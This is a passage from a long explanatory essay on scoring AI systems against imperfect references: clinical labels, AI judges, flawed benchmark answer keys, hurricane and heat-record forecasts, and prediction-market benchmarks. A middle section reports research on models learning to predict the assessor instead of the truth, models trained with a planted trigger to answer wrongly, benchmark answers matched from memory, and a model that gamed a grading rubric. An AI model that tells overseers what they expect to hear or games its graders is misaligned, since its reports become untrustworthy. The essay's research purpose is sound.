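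In at least one pilot, the hospital also used a weaker reference than the developer had. The developer of a breast ultrasound tool had scored it against pathology results, or against a physician's diagnosis after a year of follow-up. The hospital used pathology where it could, but most of its cases had only one radiologist's opinion. On those cases, the hospital could not have told whether the tool was more accurate than the radiologist.

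Even good experts may produce poor labels if the labelling task differs from their normal work. The labellers for one mammography tool saw each patient's current images but not the earlier ones, because the developers wanted people and AI to have the same information. That is reasonable for a comparison, but radiologists consider it malpractice to skip the earlier images, so the labels did not represent their best judgement.

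The hospital still went ahead with three of the five tools. Managers thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be better, and they took a similar view of bone age. The third tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and some false alarms were tolerable because radiologists would still read every scan. For the two breast cancer tools, the managers couldn't establish a benefit that would justify the risk. Each decision depended on the consequences of an error and the quality of the alternative, which is closer to what Murphy called value than to agreement. This was one hospital, though, and the tools are now several generations old.

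### AI judges and clinicians

Text is harder to label than an X-ray, and there is far more of it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Clinicians can't review all of those notes, so some companies and hospitals use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. The reference is then one more step removed from the truth, because a developer checks the judge against a few clinicians, who may be wrong, and then uses the judge, which may also be wrong, to check the system.

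Abou Mrad and colleagues collect recent studies, many of them preprints, that compare AI judges with clinicians. In one, replacing a panel of experts with an AI judge changed which of two clinical texts was rated better in 41.7% of comparisons. In another, AI judges assessed answers from a paediatric decision-support system. They agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

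The judges in the paediatric study also agreed with one another more than they did with the physicians, which suggests that they may share errors. If they do, adding more judges may not make up for an unreliable one. Panels of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

Across eight designs, AI judges were good at spotting added or altered facts in medical notes, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Their performance partly recovered when they had to look in the note for each fact from the transcript of the visit.

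The wording of the judge's instructions can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Clinicians are an inconsistent standard too. Three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

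A high agreement figure can mislead when the cases that matter are rare, as with Finley's tornadoes. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a judge grades 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms. Its agreement with clinicians is 90% whether 50 notes were unsafe and it caught 45, or only five were unsafe and it caught none.

In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 studies didn't validate the judges against human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

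### Faulty answer keys

Official assessments can be wrong even in programming and mathematics. A program either works or doesn't, but someone has to write the tests or the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three expert engineers independently reviewed each problem, so the quality control was much better than usual.

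OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the report had not asked for. For example, one report described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

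OpenAI audited only problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. That figure comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every reasonable solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Progress had slowed, with the best published score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests, rather than the models' limits, could have been the cause.

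Some models could pass the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A model that remembers the original fix can match the key even where the key is unreasonable. An equally good programmer without that memory would score lower, as System A did.

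OpenAI initially recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but the website NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks.

Similar trouble arose with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher after human review, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12.

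According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model's score rose on the corrected set while the ranking stayed similar. We would expect this from the formula for independent errors. The answer to a FrontierMath problem can be almost anything, so a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong answer in the key, and agreement is close to a × r. A faulty key then lowers all the scores in roughly the same proportion. The old scores were therefore a fairly good guide for choosing between models, but they underestimated how much mathematics AI could do.

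### Learning to predict the assessor

Developers use an assessor's labels to train systems as well as to score them. A system rewarded for matching the assessor could learn to predict the assessor's labels instead of reporting the truth.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using what they see on the screen to decide which answers are correct. One system could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, while another could learn to predict what a person watching the screen would say. Both give the same answers until a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The first system then correctly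 says the diamond is gone, and the trainers mark it wrong.

The first system corresponds to the perfect one above, with 90% agreement, and the second to the copier, with 100%. Cleaning up the labels only partly solves the problem. If the trainers keep only the cases they are sure about and have got right, both systems score 100%, and the scores don't show which one is honest. The systems would give different answers later, in cases that people can't judge, which is where people would most want the AI's help.

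The argument shows only that training could produce such a system. Predicting a person's mistakes may be harder to learn than reporting the facts, particularly if the mistakes follow no clear pattern. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker "teacher" model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, that stood in for fallible human assessors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It would have been no more accurate than the teacher if it had only learned to predict the teacher's labels. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer. Larger student models also repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

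Those results are encouraging but old, and Burns and colleagues pointed out that the real problem differs in an important way. Because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, it may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They found that a simple classifier could often read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so a model can retain the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, which made the classifier much easier to train and check than it would be if nobody knew them.

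More recent evidence from medicine is less reassuring. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model with scores from AI judges that followed a written rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it rated its answers lower for factual correctness. The model seems to have learned what the rubric rewarded while becoming somewhat less accurate. However, the second set of judges were also AI systems, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

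Sometimes the right task is to predict what the assessor will say. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging estimates that banks submitted. Traders put a lot of effort into predicting it. A trader whose contract paid out according to LIBOR needed to know the published figure, even if banks were actually paying a different rate to borrow. LIBOR was that trader's target, just as the official forecast is the target for the program that redraws it on the harbour's charts.

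### Correcting for a faulty reference

If the error rate of the reference is known, it may seem that one could just subtract it. With independent errors that is almost right, since the agreement formula can be solved for accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

For the system with 86% agreement, the correction gives its true accuracy, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%. But for System B, with 94% agreement, it gives 105%. The tester can tell from this impossible figure that the errors overlap, but a smaller overlap would produce a wrong figure that looked plausible. The correction also depends on knowing r precisely. If the reference were right 88% of the time instead of 90%, the first system's corrected accuracy would be 97%, and the correction becomes more sensitive to errors in r as r approaches 0.5.

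Epidemiologists have long used a more general version called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its original purpose was to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The same calculation works for an AI judge. Suppose a judge flags 14% of notes as unsafe, and in an earlier check against clinicians it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate of unsafe notes is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 12%.

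The correction only works if the judge performs as well on the new notes as it did in the earlier check. A new version of the note-writing software might make fewer false statements but leave out more facts, and AI judges are bad at noticing omissions. If the judge's sensitivity had fallen to 50%, the same 14% would correspond to a true rate of 20%, but the correction would still give 12%.

Often nobody knows how accurate the reference is. Statisticians then turn to latent-class models, which treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several raters. The simplest case needs only three raters and some algebra. For two raters with independent errors and accuracies a₁ and a₂, the earlier formula becomes

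2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three raters form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, which can be solved without an answer key. In an invented example, raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of cases, raters 1 and 3 on 77%, and raters 2 and 3 on 74%. If all three are right more often than not, the only solution is accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%.

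The method can give wrong estimates when raters make the same errors. Suppose the accuracies are the same, but raters 2 and 3 trained together and share many mistakes, so they agree on 85% of cases instead of 74%. The equations now give accuracies of 87% for rater 1, 98% for rater 2 and 86% for rater 3. Rater 1 is still the best of the three but looks much worse than rater 2, because raters 2 and 3 share mistakes. Practical models are more elaborate but have the same problem. Olayinka notes that they can overstate accuracy when their assumptions are wrong, and that different assumptions about how errors depend on one another can lead to materially different results.

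Some of these models also assume that every case has a single right answer. Kucharski notes that the well-known Dawid–Skene model does so, even though it allows for unreliable raters. That assumption seems doubtful for the 23 knees that the panel placed between healthy and arthritic. An alternative is to predict the whole spread of expert opinion, which keeps the disagreement as information.

When the overlap between a system's errors and the reference's is unknown, a range is safer than a corrected figure. The limits are the same as for distances on the hurricane map. System B disagrees with the reference on 6% of cases, and the reference is wrong on 10%, so System B's error rate must be between 4% and 16%, and it is in fact 8%.

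Olayinka estimates how often an AI system would agree with a new qualified reader, without addressing whether either is correct. The data came from five readers who had marked cell nuclei in images from five breast cancer patients, both with and without suggestions from a different algorithm. The system agreed with the readers about 55% of the time in both conditions. But the estimate for a new reader working without suggestions ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the modelling assumptions. The difference between the two conditions varied much less and stayed close to zero in many of the analyses. In simulations, that comparison became unreliable when the overlap between the AI's judgements and the readers' differed between conditions.

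## Is an AI weather model that beats the official forecast a better forecaster?

Hurricane forecasters usually find out within days which of them was right, while the experts who graded those knee X-rays may never learn. Once the best track is available, anyone can check both whether an AI model agreed with the official forecast and whether it beat it.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at many lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made). The model produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period whose spread gives an idea of the uncertainty. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the ensemble average alongside the official forecast. The mean track errors, in nautical miles, were as follows.

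| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: AI | AI's error relative to official | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: AI | AI's error relative to official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | −4% | 18.0 | 18.3 | +2% |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | 27.3 | 27.5 | +1% |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | 41.1 | 38.7 | −6% |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | 52.6 | 45.3 | −14% |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | 77.8 | 56.7 | −27% |
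| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | 111.9 | 87.3 | −22% |

In the Atlantic, the AI model's lead over the forecasters was slight at 12 hours, but its error was 15% to 18% lower than theirs from 24 hours onwards. Cangialosi and colleagues call the lead slight for the whole period from 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model was about as accurate as the forecasters for the first 36 hours and clearly more accurate from 48 hours.

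To make the comparison fair, the NHC scored every model on the same forecast cycles, the six-hourly times at which it issues a forecast, and left out models that were missing for more than a third of them. It also scored only output that its forecasters could have had in time to use. If a model's latest run would arrive too late, the NHC takes an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

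DeepMind's forecasts were not available early in the season, so the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. That leaves only 11 named storms in the Atlantic. The 135 forecasts at 48 hours are equivalent to far fewer than 135 independent tests, because two forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong together. The model also led mainly at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other, and a few hard-to-forecast storms could explain that pattern. The official forecasters could also consult the AI model, so the two sets of errors aren't independent.

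The AI model also did better in preliminary figures for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents data that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The AI model's track error was lower than the official forecast's at most lead times, by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October.

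But these pooled figures come mostly from Pacific storms. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific over the whole season and ten in the Atlantic, where the only hurricane came in October, after Franklin's cut-off. The 30% is therefore more comparable to the model's 22% lead in the eastern Pacific in 2025 than to its small deficit in the Atlantic. The NHC's own figures for 2026 won't be available until the best tracks are final.

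Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) makes a broader claim for the model, summarising a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026 that tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average the model gained about a day on earlier models, so its three-day forecasts were as accurate as their two-day ones. This held for track, intensity (a storm's maximum wind) and the extent of strong winds.

The NHC's 2025 track figures are consistent with this if the earlier model is the physics-based one run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the Atlantic, the mean error of DeepMind's model at 72 hours was 66.5 miles, close to the ECMWF model's 65.2 miles at 48 hours, a gain of about 24 hours. The gain over the official forecast was about 12 hours, since DeepMind's error at 60 hours was 50.8 miles and the official error at 48 hours was 49.2 miles.

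Some of the people who score the model also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, including Franklin and two co-authors of the NHC's verification report, Cangialosi and Martinez. Track error is a distance calculated by a fixed rule, so they would have little room to favor the model even if they wanted to. Still, more checks by people who haven't worked with its developer would be useful.

### What track error leaves out

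A forecast can get a storm's location right and its strength badly wrong. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model had lower track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had no skill at predicting intensity. Local 10 later described the model's intensity skill as negative.

This was partly because the model had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane properly. Training to minimise average error also tended to make it smooth out extremes, and its storms weakened too quickly. DeepMind avoided this by also training its model on the recorded winds of past storms.

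In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that adjusts its AI model's output after each run. In tests on the 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three. But it applied only to the model's single forecast, and hurricane forecasters rely more on its ensembles.

Physics-based models can have the same weakness. In 2025, ECMWF's physics-based model had an average error of 24.3 knots in its 48-hour forecasts of Atlantic winds, compared with 22.9 knots for the no-skill baseline, so its skill was −6%.

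DeepMind's model is much better at intensity, but it has not beaten the official forecast as clearly as it has on track. In the NHC's tables for the Atlantic in 2025, its intensity error was 4% to 6% lower than the official forecast's at three of the eight lead times (36 to 60 hours), equal at 72 hours, and higher at the other four. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 8% to 27% higher at every lead time. Local 10 wrote, contrary to these tables, that the model had beaten the official intensity forecast at most lead times. In Franklin's figures for 2026, the model and the official forecast were about level on intensity, and an NHC program that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

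The difference between track and intensity was clear in Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. Lowry reports that the main physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and was the closest on location. But the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the official forecast did better on the storm's strength. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) puts the margin at 20% to 40%, and adds that Brennan thought the model had performed poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

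Even for track, the usual error measure combines mistakes in timing and location, which can affect a port differently. If a storm is moving at 10 knots, a forecast that brings it to the right place six hours late is off by 60 nautical miles. So is a forecast that brings it ashore on time but 60 nautical miles down the coast. The first could keep the port closed a few hours longer than necessary, while the second could lead port staff to prepare for the wrong storm surge.

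Averages can also hide how well a model forecasts rapid intensification, which the NHC defines as a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum wind within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts, so the season average mostly reflects the other forecasts.

An ensemble's average also predicts rapid intensification poorly because, like the mean of the port's five possible winds, it can hide a one-in-five chance of a much stronger storm. Mark DeMaria, another co-author of the *Nature* paper, scored the models' probabilities of rapid intensification for 2025. DeepMind's ensemble was the best available two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range. Google updated the model's storm tracker that September, so the scores may mix two versions.

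### Accuracy and steadiness

A port receives a new forecast for a storm every six hours, and may have to act before it knows which one is right. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore also measure how much four- and five-day forecasts change from one cycle to the next. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast changed less than any of the five models they compared it with, including one that was about as accurate. DeepMind's model, which the NHC began using only in 2025, was not among the five.

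When the models shift, NHC forecasters tend to move the official forecast gradually until they are confident that the shift is a trend. Local 10 says that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because people make expensive decisions, such as ordering evacuations, based on each forecast.

In this invented example, a storm will pass 60 miles east of a port that closes whenever a storm is forecast to pass within 50 miles. The table gives five successive forecasts of how far east of the port the storm will pass.

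| Forecast | AI model | Port's decision | Official forecast | Port's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 miles | Stay open | 90 miles | Stay open |
| 2 | 40 miles | Close | 85 miles | Stay open |
| 3 | 75 miles | Reopen | 80 miles | Stay open |
| 4 | 45 miles | Close | 75 miles | Stay open |
| 5 | 65 miles | Reopen | 70 miles | Stay open |
| Mean error | 15 miles | | 20 miles | |

The AI model is more accurate on average, but a port that followed its forecasts would have changed its plans four times and closed twice unnecessarily.

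Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026, was a real case of this kind. Its track shifted well to the east in the 72 hours before its closest approach to Hawaii. DeepMind's model had a much lower average track error for the storm than any competitor, including the official forecast. But its successive forecasts for the time of closest approach jumped around, while the NHC's moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. That view is consistent with the averages, which cover positions all along the storm's path, but it is only one expert's judgment about a single storm.

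The problem is common enough that Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between cycles. But steadiness alone isn't worth much, because a forecast that never changed would be perfectly steady, and a forecaster who responds slowly to a real shift gives people less warning. The port in the example would do better to count the needless closures and late warnings each forecast would have caused than to choose between an accuracy score and a steadiness score.

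### Record-breaking weather

There are too few hurricanes to show whether AI models cope with weather more extreme than anything in their training data, but record-breaking temperatures and winds are much more common. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, a period that closely matches the AI models' training data. They identified the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

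Over all of 2020, three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. But for record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short range.

The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. They suggest the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations still apply in conditions nobody has observed. They found similar results in both years, across seasons and in many climate zones. HRES also beat versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

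This design's weak point is that the researchers chose cases by their outcomes. Suppose a record has a 10% chance of occurring each day, and two forecasters receive Brier scores, where lower is better. One honestly forecasts 10% every day, and the other always forecasts 100%.

| Days scored | Says 10% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Only days with a record | 0.81 | 0 |
| All days | 0.09 | 0.90 |

On the days with a record, the alarmist gets a perfect score. Over all days, the honest forecaster's average is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, and the alarmist's is ten times worse. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, which Lerch and colleagues analysed in 2017. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it no longer rewards honesty once someone selects the cases by their outcomes.

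The same thing can happen with a forecast of a single temperature. Suppose that on four days a physics-based model predicts 40 °C, and the temperature reaches 40 °C on one of them and 36 °C on the other three. A second forecaster has the same information but has learned to minimise squared error, so it predicts the mean, 37 °C, every time. On the 40 °C day, the first forecast is exactly right and the second is three degrees too low. Over all four days, the average squared error is 12 for the first and 3 for the second.

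*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the AI models' apparent weakness comes from comparing a forecast of the mean with a single forecast run. Developers trained the AI models to minimise squared error, so the models' forecasts estimate a mean, while HRES predicts one physically possible course of the weather. For record-breaking heat in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES had predicted a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. Predicting higher temperatures helps HRES on record days, even if it contains no more information than the average.

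Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They warned against relying on record days alone and counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also repeated the count after raising or lowering each model's forecasts by varying amounts, which should help a model whose forecasts are merely too muted. HRES still offered a better trade-off between misses and false alarms.

For the second check, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. Smoothing can't easily explain this, because choosing cases by the forecast should favour an accurate estimate of the mean, as it does over the four days in the example. But the set of cases was much smaller and involved only one AI model. Wessel and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2026 in which AI forecasts,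 after the best possible statistical correction, contained more information about extremes than physics-based forecasts did. Those studies fitted the corrections to the same data they used for scoring, so it is still unclear whether the older AI models really had less information about records.

### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, which is closely related to DeepMind's hurricane model. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from 2022, both raw and after the kind of standard statistical correction that weather services apply before publishing a forecast. All the forecasts were for temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

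To concentrate on extremes without selecting days by their outcomes, the researchers used a threshold-weighted score. An ensemble gives a probability F(z) that the temperature will be no higher than z, for every possible z. If the observed temperature is y and the threshold of interest is t, the score is

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, taken over all z from t upwards,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the temperature turned out to be no higher than z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over every temperature above the threshold. Lower is better, and differences between forecasts below the threshold have no effect.

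For example, suppose the threshold is 40 °C and a forecast gives a 10% chance of 42 °C and a 90% chance of staying below 40 °C. If the day stays below 40 °C, the score is 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. If it reaches 42 °C, the score is 2 × 0.9², or 1.62. An alarmist who is certain of 42 °C scores 2 on the cool day and 0 on the hot one. If the true chance of 42 °C is 10%, the honest forecast averages 0.18, which is better than the alarmist's 1.8. Exaggerating isn't rewarded because the cool days still count. The score also depends on how hot it gets, since an unexpected 44 °C would raise the honest forecaster's score from 1.62 to 3.62.

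On this score, WeatherNext 2's three-day forecasts beat the raw physics-based ensemble's by 22% to 24% at every threshold from moderately hot days to records. Three other measures for records follow, the last two also for three-day forecasts.

| | Raw physics-based ensemble | Corrected physics-based ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
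| Records observed for each record expected | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The most striking difference is in the first row. For example, twelve hours before London broke its temperature record in July 2022, every member of the physics-based ensemble still forecast too low a temperature, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

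But the first row also counts only cases in which a record occurred, so it suffers from the forecaster's dilemma. An ensemble can miss fewer records by predicting too many, as the corrected physics-based one did when its forecasts implied about 100 records for every 72 that happened. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to the raw ensemble's 50, which gave it more chances to include a record. The Brier scores are better evidence because they cover all days and adjust for the number of members. On those scores, both AI ensembles beat the corrected physics-based one, but by less than their lead over the raw one in the first row might suggest.

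The result also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that its forecasts start from. In 2022, that analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than either AI ensemble at 72 hours, but not at 84 hours.

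The developers had trained both AI systems partly on the operational analysis, so the systems had learned some of its peculiarities, such as its detailed temperatures in mountains. By contrast, an earlier AI model trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst against the operational analysis. Similarly, a medical system agrees more with its labels when it shares their errors.

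Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent reference. WeatherNext 2 again had the better Brier score for records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The difference in missed records was much smaller than before. Between 50% and 52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

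Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because the ensembles learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles did no worse than the physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022, but they accept that AI models may still have limits outside the range of their training data. They tested only one year and did not test cold or wind, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues described their own evaluation of AI ensembles as ongoing.

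Both findings can be right. A single temperature forecast from GraphCast is likely to be too low on a record-breaking day, whatever the statistical reason. Someone who can act on probabilities would probably have done better in 2022 with either of the AI ensembles.

Hurricane forecasters face the same problem with selected cases when they score forecasts of rapid intensification. The NHC uses the critical success index, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. (Finley's tornado forecasts would get 28/123, or 0.23.) Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecast had a higher index than the models for storms that rapidly intensified between 2023 and 2025. But including only those storms leaves out false alarms for storms that never rapidly intensified.

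They also compared errors over all cases in which rapid intensification was either happening or forecast, which is fairer. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, while in the eastern Pacific some models beat it at longer lead times. Wessel and colleagues doubt that there are enough tropical cyclones for the kind of statistical test they ran on heat. That test used hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases from a single year, while the Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025.

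## How can a forecast be scored before the outcome is known?

It may take months or years to find out whether a forecast about an election, a war or an economy was right, and by then the developer of an AI forecaster may have replaced it several times. Evaluators who want a score sooner often compare the system's forecast with the current price on a prediction market. Traders on such a market buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so evaluators read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Some platforms instead publish a combined forecast from their users, which evaluators can use in the same way.

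In this invented example, the price is 0.60 but the true chance of the event is 0.80.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared distance from the price | Expected Brier score on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Better informed than the market | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Worse informed than the market | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The copier gets a perfect score against the price, and the other two tie, although one of them has much more information than the market and the other has much less.

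Market prices are fairly good forecasts on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But prices can match overall frequencies and still be wrong about individual questions. If half the events priced at 0.60 had a true chance of 0.80 and the other half 0.40, about 60% of them would happen, as the price implied. Someone who could tell the two groups apart could still forecast these events much better than the market price.

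Whether the price ranks systems correctly depends on how their errors are related to its own. If a forecast's error is its difference from the true chance, then over many questions

average squared distance from the price = system's squared error + price's squared error − 2 × overlap,

where the overlap is the average product of the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, the overlap is zero and the price ranks systems correctly, as a fallible expert does on yes/no questions. A copier makes exactly the price's errors, so the terms on the right cancel to zero. Any system that can look up the price may share some of its errors.

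Evaluators also have good reason to want a less noisy measure than outcomes. In the example above, the copier scores better than the better-informed forecaster whenever the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. The better-informed forecaster would need about 64 independent questions like this one for its expected lead to be twice the standard error of that lead. If the true chance were 0.65 instead of 0.80, and the better-informed forecaster said so, it would need about 1,500.

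### How ForecastBench works

The best-known public test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench poses 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict statistics. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, are market questions taken from forecasting platforms.

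FRI builds each set of questions about ten days before the forecasts are due and records the market prices at that time. Entrants on the Tournament leaderboard, where developers can use web search and other tools, receive those prices with the questions, but models on the Baseline leaderboard do not. FRI updates the scores every night as questions resolve, and a new model joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. The overall score gives equal weight to dataset and market questions.

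Paleka, Goel and colleagues wrote in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that ForecastBench scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast. A system could match the crowd's forecast just by finding it online. By August 2026, the market scores came from resolved questions, but the market price still affected them because FRI used it to measure question difficulty.

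FRI needs such a measure because forecasters answer different questions, some of them much harder than others. For each market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. (For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a statistical model.) It then converts the average to a scale called the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

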